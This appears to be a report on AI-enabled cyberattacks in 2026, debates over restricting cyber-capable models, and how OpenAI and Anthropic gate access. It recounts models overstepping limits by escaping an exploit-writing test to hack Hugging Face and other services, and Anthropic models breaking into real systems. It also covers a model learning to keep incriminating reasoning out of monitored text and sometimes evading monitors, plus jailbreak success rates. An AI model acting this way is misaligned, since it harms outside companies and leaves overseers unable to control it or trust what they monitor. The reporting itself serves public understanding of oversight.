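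The NCSC's "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks came in the autumn. Most of the attention went to what officials call agentic offensive frameworks, programs in which an AI model divides a goal into steps, runs the tools, reads the results and chooses what to do next. Many of them were written for legitimate security testing. One, ARTEX, came out in July, and attackers adopted it within weeks. Microsoft found a group aligned with the Chinese state using it to try to sign in to cloud accounts at more than 2,250 organisations. The group sometimes went from first contact to privileged access in under three hours. The security company CrowdStrike traced a second campaign to a different group in China. That campaign targeted more than 200 organisations and planted malware at nine, according to The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026). This is a success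 rate of less than one in twenty, the kind Zhuo and colleagues were describing.

On 5 December the FBI warned that campaigns of this kind had been hitting several infrastructure sectors around the world since at least October. It named no victims and gave no number. The US cyber agency CISA had said that week that it had responded to "numerous" incidents in the United States, some at infrastructure organisations. The Hacker News points out that CISA did not distinguish attempted break-ins from successful ones.

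There is good evidence that attackers used AI at Monterrey, in the espionage campaign and in the attacks that Microsoft and CrowdStrike traced. For the wider rise in such attacks, the public mostly has to rely on the agencies' statements. In other events, AI involvement is only suspected. Technology failures disrupted services across the United States in the weeks before the FBI's warning, and officials attributed most of them to technical faults (Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). The Agriculture Department did report a cyber incident, but it may not have involved AI.

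The timing of the rise is also not entirely clear. In early November, British officials still said that experts had seen no increase in exploitation to match the surge in newly found flaws, but three weeks later the NCSC dated its marked rise to September. Both could be true, because attackers who switch from older tools to AI raise the number of AI-assisted attacks without necessarily raising the total by much.

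The forecasts are more alarming than the attacks recorded so far. The Five Eyes agencies expected frontier models to transform attack and defence, and wrote that the timeline "is not years, it is months". In August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, gave hospitals and water plants a similar warning (Pacifici, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*). Some of these companies sell the defences they recommended, but the Five Eyes agencies don't have that commercial motive.

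### The argument for restriction

The case for restricting a model that is good at cyberattacks depends on four claims about the harm:

1. It falls on people who neither built the model nor chose to use it.
2. It can spread to many operators at once, because they share software.
3. A hostile state can inflict it on purpose.
4. Withdrawing the model afterwards does not undo it.

If these claims are true, a developer should limit access first and widen it later, instead of releasing the model to everyone and waiting to see what goes wrong.

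Outsiders clearly bear the harm. A patient whose operation the hospital cancels never agreed to the model's terms of use, and the developer doesn't pay for the delay. The people harmed aren't the developer's customers, so they can't press it to change by taking their money elsewhere. But restriction can also harm outsiders. If a rural hospital could have used the model to find holes in its network, and the developer turned it away, its patients bear that risk without having agreed to it. Harm to outsiders is a good reason not to let the developer's sales decide whether a model is restricted, but it doesn't show that restriction is always safer.

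Shared software has already helped attackers reach many victims at once. In one case Anthropic describes, criminals broke into a software provider and used it to take data from about 200 of its customers. Physical damage is less likely to spread this way, because two waterworks may run the same version of Windows but have completely different pumps. An attacker would have to study each plant, although the Monterrey case suggests that a model can do some of that work. Shared software also helps defenders, because one good patch protects everyone who installs it. This is a reason to give the software's maintainers a model first, as Anthropic did in April, but not to withhold it from everyone.

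There is plenty of evidence for the claim about hostile states. In the year to May 2026, the NCSC handled more than 200 incidents affecting British infrastructure and its suppliers, and believed that about 75 per cent had links to states (RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*). That figure covers only the incidents the agency handled, not all attacks. States may also have uses for access that criminals don't. Infosecurity Magazine's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber-Attacks on UK Critical Infrastructure, NCSC Warns* quotes a warning that adversaries are already placing footholds in infrastructure that they could use to cause mass disruption during a conflict.

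Yet the most dangerous states have the least need for an American company's model, because they already have skilled hackers and China has its own AI developers. Restriction probably does more to hold back weaker states and criminal gangs. It could still slow a strong state somewhat, since a model might let it attack more targets at once than its trained people can handle.

If a model runs on the developer's own servers, closing an account stops that user's next request but doesn't undo the harm already done. Anthropic banned the spies' accounts over ten days as it found them, but evidence suggested that by then the group had passed its access to some of the victims on to other teams, who no longer needed those accounts. The French-speaking activist corrupted a victim's backups so that restoring them would bring the infection back.

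Withdrawing something that people can copy works even less well. ARTEX was removed from the developer platform GitHub on 8 October after reports of abuse. Researchers later counted 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between June and late November, and 7,596 of them first appeared after the removal. Some belonged to legitimate testers. ARTEX is a framework that needs a model to run it, but an open-weight model would be just as hard to recall.

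The argument also depends on attackers being able to do much more with the restricted model than with the ones they already have, a claim people often leave out. Without it, restriction would prevent none of the harm, even if the harm is everything the four claims describe. The main objection disputes this claim.

### Defenders need these models too

Zhuo and colleagues argue that limits on access stop working once models become widely available, because somebody will leak them, copy them or independently build an equivalent. They expect attacks by AI agents whatever developers do, so they think defenders should learn to attack their own systems first. Some evidence suggests this works. Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, used Claude to imitate attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant, and it saved them a great deal of time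 (Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure*). Anthropic made a similar point in November 2025 when it explained why it kept releasing models that spies had misused. It wrote that the abilities that make Claude useful in an attack also make it "crucial for cyber defense".

But Dave Chismon of the NCSC argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). At a power station, for example, a defender's AI agent that blocks the wrong connection could shut down a turbine, whereas an attacker whose agent makes a mistake loses a few pounds and tries again. A defender who finds a flaw also has to get it fixed and install the patch, while an attacker can use it at once. Releasing a model to both sides at the same time therefore helps attackers more.

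Zhuo and colleagues don't want everyone to have attack tools either. They propose confining offensive agents to audited cyber ranges and using models that can only defend to pass on what the agents learn. This is itself a form of restricted access. Their objection is an argument against relying on restriction alone, and against making the list of approved users so narrow that it excludes water utilities.

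The other half of the objection is harder to answer, because most intrusions don't need a highly capable model. The autumn's attacks relied on familiar weaknesses, and the NCSC judged that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of what it had seen. Woodward and Rogoyski reached much the same view of the campaigns they studied, in which AI increased the exploitation of existing gaps but did not create access "where cyber-hygiene is sound". If attackers are getting in through old passwords and cheap open models, keeping Mythos Preview from the public does nothing to stop them.

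Supporters of restriction can reply that old weaknesses survive in infrastructure. An operator that can't patch until next spring remains vulnerable to published flaws, so a model that turns those flaws into working exploits is dangerous to it even without discovering new ones. The NCSC considers it highly likely that by 2028 attackers will use AI against known flaws in the old technology that Britain's infrastructure runs on, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The Zero Energy results suggest that the good security practices that would prevent today's attacks may also be less reliable against stronger models.

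Attackers may also stick to simple methods partly because they can't get the best models. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal who attacked about thirty AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen routes to a pre-release version of Claude, all of which failed. He evidently thought the restricted model was worth having, but we can't tell from one case how much more damage it would have let him do, and Anthropic can't count misuse it didn't notice.

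On the evidence so far, the objection is right about the present. The attacks of autumn 2026 relied mostly on tools and models that no restriction covered, and a small utility would gain more from separating its plant from its office network than from any developer's release decision. The case for restriction rests on possible future attacks in which a model gets past a barrier, such as the single-password login page at Monterrey, that would have stopped earlier models.

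## How developers decide that a model needs limits

To restrict a model before anyone misuses it, a developer has to judge from tests how much harm the model could do. By 2025, twelve AI companies had published safety frameworks, which describe how the companies will make this judgement and act on it.

### How a safety framework works

OpenAI used its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) to decide what to do with GPT-6 Astra. The framework deals only with severe harm, by which OpenAI means an event that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. An attack that closed one hospital for a week would fall far below this level, as would the attacks on infrastructure described so far. A model could therefore be very useful to criminals without causing the kind of harm the framework is meant to prevent.

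Developers start with a threat model, an account of how an AI model could lead to harm on that scale. For Astra, OpenAI considered three catastrophes: an exploit that spreads by itself through widely used software, the disruption of industrial control systems or other critical infrastructure, and a break-in at international financial systems that costs billions. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), staff asked in each case whether the model would reduce the skill, time or money that an attacker needs.

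A developer uses its threat models to set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which it promises stronger safeguards. OpenAI has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model is High if it makes an existing danger significantly worse, and OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model is Critical if it could create a new kind of threat, and OpenAI must then have safeguards during development as well, even if it never intends to release the model.

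Staff then test the model, starting with automated tests. They decide beforehand what score would suggest that the model has reached a threshold. If the results are unclear, experts can follow up with a slower investigation. OpenAI's policy is to test a version that rarely refuses requests, and to give it the best available tools, to find out what a determined attacker could do with the model. Even then, OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound.

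The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across OpenAI. The group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold, reads a second report on the safeguards, and recommends whether to release the model. Senior management can accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The group may consult outside experts, but the experts have no vote.

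### Where the cyber thresholds lie

OpenAI rates a model High for cybersecurity if it can automate whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", or automate finding and exploiting useful flaws. It rates a model Critical if it can develop working zero-day exploits "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. OpenAI doesn't state how many systems count as "many".

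Google DeepMind's 2025 framework uses a different kind of cyber threshold, which a model crosses if it helps attackers enough with high-impact attacks to add severe expected harm. This is closer to what the public cares about, but it is hard to test because someone has to estimate how much harm attackers would do with and without the model. OpenAI, by contrast, can show in a laboratory that a model has broken into a hardened browser on its own, but it then has to judge how much that matters outside the laboratory.

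Anthropic's 2025 policy had no binding cyber threshold. The company listed cyber operations as a capability it would keep investigating, and mentioned tiered access as a possible response. So the year's best-known restriction, on Mythos Preview, did not come from a threshold.

### The Hugging Face incident

Debates about release mostly concern what customers might do with a model, but a model can also attack a real company during its developer's own tests, without a criminal telling it to. In July 2026, OpenAI was running its own models on ExploitGym, the exploit-writing benchmark, when they broke out of the test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they also got into four other services.

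On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI staff, who traced the alert to agents that were using an improvised message board to move through the network. The staff on duty decided that the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The tool had detected the agents' activity, so better detection would not have been enough without a rule about when to stop the test.

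OpenAI concluded from retrospective tests that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident. If that is right, the company had weaker safeguards on the models it used internally than on its public products. Restricted release does not address this problem, because these models had not been released to anyone.

OpenAI responded by limiting its own use of its models. It first suspended research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, while smaller training runs and tests continued (OpenAI, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026, and a later update). Forlini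 reports that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety.

OpenAI also changed what happens after an alert. Its monitoring system is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary and staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. This reverses the default on 27 June, when staff needed a reason to stop the test. The company estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

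The new rule depends on the monitor detecting that something is wrong. The monitor's input includes the model's chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before acting. OpenAI found that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it wrote there, and less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told Astra to evade the company's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI was relying more on monitoring while its models were becoming harder to monitor, although these results do not mean that Astra tries to hide things in ordinary use.

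### From "cannot rule out" to general release

Astra was in development at the time of the Hugging Face incident but was not involved in it. On 7 August OpenAI announced that after a few days of tests it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It began adding safeguards without waiting for proof. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company tightened protection of the model's weights, restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, and paused internal work with the model that did not meet the stricter rules. A White House official confirmed that OpenAI had told the administration about the delay. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that no leading lab had previously committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risk.

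By 1 September OpenAI had decided that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. In the expert-led tests on a browser and an operating system, OpenAI's staff had supervised the model without offering ideas or steering its research. Astra took 29 hours to break into a version of the browser that turned out to lack some of the usual protections, and another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official release. It broke into the operating system in less than 12 hours.

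This is good evidence that the model met the threshold's "without human intervention" condition, but two targets are not clearly "many". Irregular had also seen no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The framework allows OpenAI to weigh all the evidence together, and here OpenAI chose the more cautious rating. The UK's AI Security Institute later said that the model's success on the institute's Zero Energy range supported the rating.

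OpenAI had to prepare for two dangers, a malicious user and a model that acts without permission. It matched its safeguards to the evidence for each:

| What OpenAI had found | What it did |
|---|---|
| Early tests could not rule out Critical ability | Isolated Astra's test environments, protected its weights and paused work that fell short of the new rules |
| Astra could exploit zero-days in hardened software without guidance | Trained it to refuse more harmful requests and held back its most advanced cyber functions |
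| Some accounts showed signs of higher risk | Made Astra refuse a wider range of cyber requests from those accounts |
| Other OpenAI models had attacked outside companies during a test | Trained Astra to respect limits and added monitoring that can stop a task |

To test the last of these safeguards, OpenAI gave Astra very hard ExploitGym tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the tasks. Astra never attempted such an attack, while GPT-5.6 Sol did in 56% of these tests. Six days after release, OpenAI added a caution to the System Card that finding no failures in its tests does not establish that the model is reliable elsewhere, partly because models can sometimes tell that they are being tested.

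OpenAI also measured resistance to jailbreaks, inputs that make a model give help its developer trained it to refuse. Astra refused 91.5% of the cyber requests in this test, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The comparison exaggerates the improvement, because OpenAI had attacker models write the prompts to beat earlier GPT models. But half of the prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used in training Astra, so Astra can probably resist some attacks unlike those it was trained on.

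Even so, 8.5% of the attacks worked. If the attempts were independent, someone who tried ten such prompts would have a better than even chance of getting at least one past the model. In the public service, that person would also have to get past software that scans conversations and would risk losing the account, but the test included neither. OpenAI's searches for new jailbreaks did find some that worked against the model and its safeguards together, and the company added protections against them.

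OpenAI released Astra to the general public on 3 September, after its Safety Advisory Group had made a recommendation and its leadership had decided that the safeguards were sufficient. Ordinary customers got a version with much of its cyber ability blocked. This version completed 2.4% of tasks that required writing an exploit to prove that a flaw was real, compared with 92% for the version for vetted defenders.

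Whether OpenAI followed its own framework is debatable. The 2025 version requires the company to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI also wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. But it was still rewriting the document on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and smaller-scale training had continued.

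A strict reader of the halt clause could say that OpenAI should have stopped all work on Astra. OpenAI could reply that its August finding was only preliminary and that it had new safeguards by the time it confirmed the Critical rating. On the same day, it announced the rating and said the safeguards were good enough for release, so the public never saw the clause applied to a model with a confirmed Critical rating. Nobody outside the company had the authority to decide which reading was correct.

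### Pauses at Anthropic

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic found evidence that its own models had broken into real systems during tests for which it had switched off their normal cyber safeguards. Anthropic then paused some training and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its previous work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

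Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, called the companies' changes of pace a good first step. But he told Fortune (2026) that the world needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" and that serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing. Each company had decided for itself when to pause and resume, and outsiders had little way to check those decisions.

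On 24 November Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). The companies had found some of these models hard to contain or control in tests. Some staff thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. There was also debate about keeping future models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe, as the Hugging Face incident also showed.

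Six days later Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text and other data. The company also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable. Amodei said no particular incident had led to these steps.

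The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Such forecasting models are rough, but a small effect is plausible because Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research and other companies have not agreed to wait. The delay's stated purpose was to improve Anthropic's own security, and it helps much more with that, because engineers can do a lot in six weeks. It probably gives the world's hospitals and water companies much less than six weeks of extra time.

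### Why biology was different

Developers had earlier faced this kind of decision over biological weapons, and they released the models with added protections. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 to the public under stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon. Two months later OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which it treated as having High capability in biology, with extra filters and monitoring.

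The cases differ partly because the models were at different levels. Astra is Critical for cybersecurity but only High for biology, where it scored below the threshold on all four tests that OpenAI now uses to look for Critical ability. If a later model passed them, the framework would require OpenAI to halt development, as it does for cybersecurity. But OpenAI had already withheld some cyber functions from ordinary users at the High level. In its tests, the standard version of GPT-5.6 Sol completed 5% of the tasks that required an exploit to prove a flaw, while the version for vetted defenders completed 90%.

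Filters also suit biology better than cybersecurity. Making a biological weapon takes laboratory work, and OpenAI expects anyone attempting it to come back repeatedly for help as experiments fail. A filter that misses one request may catch a later one. But an exploit can be ready to use as soon as the model has written it, so one missed request may be enough for an attack.

Biology filters also block fewer legitimate users than security filters do. Few customers need help with dangerous pathogens, and in OpenAI's tests Astra's refusal training left 97.8% of harmless biology requests unaffected. But security engineers often need a working exploit to find out whether a flaw is serious. A filter that stops criminals from getting exploits will stop these engineers too, as the 2.4% completion rate shows. The request looks the same in both cases, so the developer has to consider who is making it.

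In cybersecurity, defenders can spend a three-month head start patching flaws. The same delay would do much less to protect people against a new disease, so the case for temporary restrictions is stronger in cybersecurity, provided that defenders use the time.

### Who checks the developer

OpenAI wrote the definition of Critical, ran most of the tests, judged its own safeguards and then earned money from selling Astra. This gave it a financial reason to find the model safe enough. In its favour, OpenAI did give Astra the rating that brought more work and delay, although calling a model uniquely powerful is also good advertising. The conflict of interest is more serious when the company decides whether its safeguards are sufficient, because the framework has no fixed score for that decision and the company loses sales with every further week of testing.

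The problem extends beyond OpenAI. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the field's newness can't fully explain the low scores.

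In many of the frameworks, companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" when discussing serious steps like pausing development. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. These scores measure what companies promised on paper, and the researchers accept that their actual behavior may be better or worse. But vague promises make it hard for an outsider to tell whether a company has kept them. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* similarly called the High standard in the 2025 version "super vague".

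Stelling and colleagues also found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors. OpenAI's framework allows it to lower its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. To do so, OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the change, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer. Even with these conditions, if several companies had such a clause, one careless release could lead them all to lower their safeguards.

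Governments have begun to attach legal consequences to these documents. OpenAI published a separate governance framework in May 2026 to explain how its practices fit the rules in California and the European Union (OpenAI (2026)). California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework. The risk of a fine encourages companies to follow their frameworks, but it also gives them a reason to promise less in them.

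Outside evaluators are the main answer to the criticism that developers assess their own models. Before Astra's release, OpenAI gave Irregular access to the model and published Irregular's finding about fully hardened targets, which did not entirely match OpenAI's own account. Four private companies also looked for jailbreaks and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one.

Outsiders can also test a model with different questions. In OpenAI's own biology test, Astra responded safely to 99.8% of the most severe requests. When SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested a version with safeguards on its own set of harmful requests, the model refused 82.9% of them. The figures are not directly comparable, because SecureBio may have included milder requests, but the gap shows that results can depend heavily on who writes the test.

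These evaluators saw only what the developer chose to show them, but Anthropic and OpenAI have since given some of them more access. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organizations publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

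With this kind of access, an evaluator might have learned about the alert of 27 June, which the public heard about two months later. Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. But a bank examiner works for an authority that can order the bank to change its practices, while METR can only publish its findings and hope that the company, its customers or the government will act.

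## How access for vetted users works

Anthropic and OpenAI vet users and relax their models' safeguards for those who pass, because a filter can't distinguish a security engineer's request for an exploit from a criminal's. In April 2026, only organisations that Anthropic had picked could use its strongest model for security work. By December, individual researchers could apply if they had a passport and a paid subscription.

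### Project Glasswing

Anthropic started Project Glasswing with eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations brought the total to about fifty. Anthropic priced Mythos Preview at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, and set aside $100 million in credits to cover partners' use. It also promised to donate $4 million to open-source security organisations.

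The list grew on 2 June, when Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new partners in more than 15 countries. Some came from sectors mostly missing from the first group, such as power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting the model. Anthropic estimated that for most of its partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, far more than a town's waterworks serves.

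At first, partners had to keep what they learned confidential. Critics complained that this left smaller organisations exposed, according to Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting*, and Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, asked Anthropic to reconsider. In May the company began telling partners that they could share findings, tools and code outside the programme at their own discretion (The Star's *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (2026)). Becker's Hospital Review quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying that partners had asked for confidentiality at the outset. Keeping an unpatched flaw secret protects the people who run the software, but it is less clear whom Anthropic protected by also keeping the partners' methods secret.

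Anthropic follows the industry's usual rule for flaws in other people's software and publishes the details 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch comes out if that is sooner, so that users have time to update. Before then, an outside security firm usually reproduces the flaw and reassesses its severity, and the software's maintainers learn of it privately (Anthropic's *About this dashboard*).

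### What the partners found

Anthropic reported that by 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. A partner bank used the model to help stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. But the figure of 10,000 is hard to assess because Anthropic gave no total for the flaws that partners had confirmed or patched.

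There is a better record for open-source software, where Anthropic itself used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 projects. The model flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. By 22 May those had got this far:

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Checked by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Real, at any severity | 1,587 |
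| Real, and high or critical | 1,094 |
| High or critical flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Reported flaws known to have a patch | 75 |

About nine in ten of the checked flaws were real, but only 62% deserved the high or critical rating the model gave them. One of the confirmed flaws was in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. An attacker could have exploited it to run a fake banking website that looked genuine to visitors. wolfSSL's maintainers have patched the flaw.

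Only 14% of the reported flaws had a known patch. Anthropic gave three reasons: most reports were recent, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and many maintainers were overloaded. Some maintainers had asked the company to send reports more slowly. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that almost nothing had been patched and that something about the data seemed "fishy". He also objected to Anthropic's refusal to release details (Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*).

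Later figures make the first of Anthropic's reasons less convincing. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 1,596 open-source flaws of all severities and knew of 97 patches, according to figures that a software engineer copied to a security mailing list (Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). By 2 November it had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects and knew of 629 patches. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by May, three in five of the May reports would still have had no known patch more than five months later. Some of those reports may not have needed a patch, because Anthropic had sent 1,129 reports unchecked at the maintainers' request.

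VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, reviewed the details Anthropic had published by then. It found that less than 10% of the model's findings had reached maintainers, and that 18 of the published flaws had been fixed before Anthropic reported them. Anthropic's checking spares maintainers false alarms, but a real flaw stays open while it waits to be checked.

Companies patch their own code faster. In three weeks, customers of Claude Security, a scanning tool that Anthropic sells to businesses, used the weaker Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. They had staff to do the work and didn't have to go through a volunteer maintainer.

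### Claude Fable and Claude Mythos

When access was limited to a list of 200 partners, everyone else had a weaker model. In June, Anthropic addressed this by selling one model as two products, the public Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5, which it describes as the same underlying model with different safeguards. It did the same in September with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which it calls "two configurations" of one model, and again in November with version 5.2.

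Separate AI systems called classifiers check every request to Fable. If they detect offensive cybersecurity or certain kinds of biology, a weaker model usually answers instead and the user sees a notice. For Fable 5.2, cyber requests go to Opus 4.8 and biology requests go to the newer Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. Some AI development tasks also go to Opus 5. If someone tries to extract Fable's hidden reasoning, no model answers. The classifiers also check files and search results, so material the user didn't type can trigger a switch.

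In Anthropic's tests of Fable 5, the classifiers kept the model from making any progress on cyberattack tasks, but the testers weren't trying to get around them. Fable handed over to a weaker model in fewer than 5% of sessions. This average is of little use to defenders, since most customers aren't doing security work. Anthropic warns that Fable will often hand over even on routine security tasks. It also doesn't recommend Fable for professional biology research, because the filters catch a large share of ordinary questions about subjects like drug design. Biologists can apply to a separate programme that adjusts those filters.

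This design lets Anthropic earn money from its best model while it withholds the model's most dangerous skill. Mythos 5 also cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview. But outsiders could not jailbreak Mythos Preview, because Anthropic kept it from the public altogether. Fable still has the dangerous skill, so the public is protected only as long as the classifiers work.

### Applying for access

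OpenAI was the first to take applications, launching Trusted Access for Cyber in February with automated identity checks. It later added higher tiers for users who gave more proof that they were defenders (PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*). By June, approved customers could use GPT-5.5 with fewer refusals or apply for GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version built for penetration testing and similar work (OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*). In August, OpenAI reorganised the scheme, now called Daybreak, into two tiers, Blue and Red (CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Daybreak will expand to offer specialized cyber services*).

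Anthropic's equivalent programme at first covered only its Opus and Sonnet models. In October the company added Mythos and divided the programme into three tiers, described in its *Cyber Verification Program*.

| Tier | Who can apply | What it is for | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Responding to attacks, studying malware, confirming flaws | Anthropic aims to decide in two days |
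| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | 75 users; two-week target, currently slower |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | 25 users; joint review with the US government |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Much the same work as Defense Access | Fewer refusals on some models, but not on Astra |
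| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Separate approval, and again for GPT-6 Cyber |

Applicants to either company first describe their security work and prove their identity. Individuals show a government ID, and Anthropic may also ask them for a live selfie. Organisations give details such as a business registration number. A company that wants Red Team Access for its own testers must also provide evidence of expertise, such as professional certificates or a redacted report from an earlier test.

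Applicants must then secure their accounts. OpenAI requires individuals to sign in with a physical security key, which is much harder to steal than a password. Anthropic requires every member to use multi-factor authentication, and from 15 December even the lowest tier will need a kind that resists fake login pages. For Red Team Access, an organisation must also state that it runs background checks and controls its testers' devices.

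Approval covers particular work, and members of either scheme may test only systems they own or have permission to test. Anthropic bans extortion and physical damage in every tier, and OpenAI bans the resale of access. Once a company is approved, its administrator usually has to switch on the relaxed safeguards for particular staff or projects. Even then, the model may refuse some requests.

For Mythos-class models, Anthropic stores customers' data for 30 days, with some exemptions, and normally requires that people be able to review whatever its automated checks flag. It can narrow or withdraw access at its discretion if it sees a violation. OpenAI can suspend customers without a refund and holds most of them liable, without the usual cap, for any harm to third parties that results from breaking its terms.

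Anthropic and OpenAI have different ideas of who counts as a defender. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* said that the company would be more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, because those customers might use the model for other purposes. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) lists defence and law enforcement organisations among the 2,000 organisations and workspaces that the company had approved by September.

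They also differ in who can use their best models. OpenAI first gave Astra's full cyber abilities to "alpha testers", who were organisations and people that protect critical infrastructure, including the US government and companies it declined to name. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features* that the company planned to extend these abilities through Daybreak Blue once it was confident in the safeguards. In late November OpenAI was still working on that. Blue members got Astra with its ordinary safeguards, and those who wanted fewer refusals had to use other models, such as GPT-6 Sol. Anthropic's lowest tier, by contrast, includes Mythos 5.2.

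### Using the results without the model

A small hospital may have no one who could use an exploit-writing model, even if the hospital were approved for access. In August both companies began offering such customers the results of their models' work instead of direct access. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that misuse is most likely when someone can give the model instructions directly, and much less likely when they receive only a patch or a security alert. Business customers can now have Mythos 5 scan their code through Claude Security. They receive a list of flaws with suggested fixes, and a person must approve each fix.

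OpenAI relies more on intermediaries. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) names Accenture, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and other firms that use its cyber models on behalf of clients, who get no access to the models themselves. Anthropic also approves security firms for this kind of work, but it doesn't yet accept products that let a firm's customers write their own prompts.

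These services still reveal some information an attacker could use. Anthropic intends its scanner for code the customer owns, but open-source code is public, and a dishonest customer could try to submit somebody else's code. That customer would get a list of flaws but would still have to write the exploits with a weaker model. This is a real obstacle if Epoch AI is right that exploit-writing distinguished Mythos Preview from other models.

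### Where the controls fail

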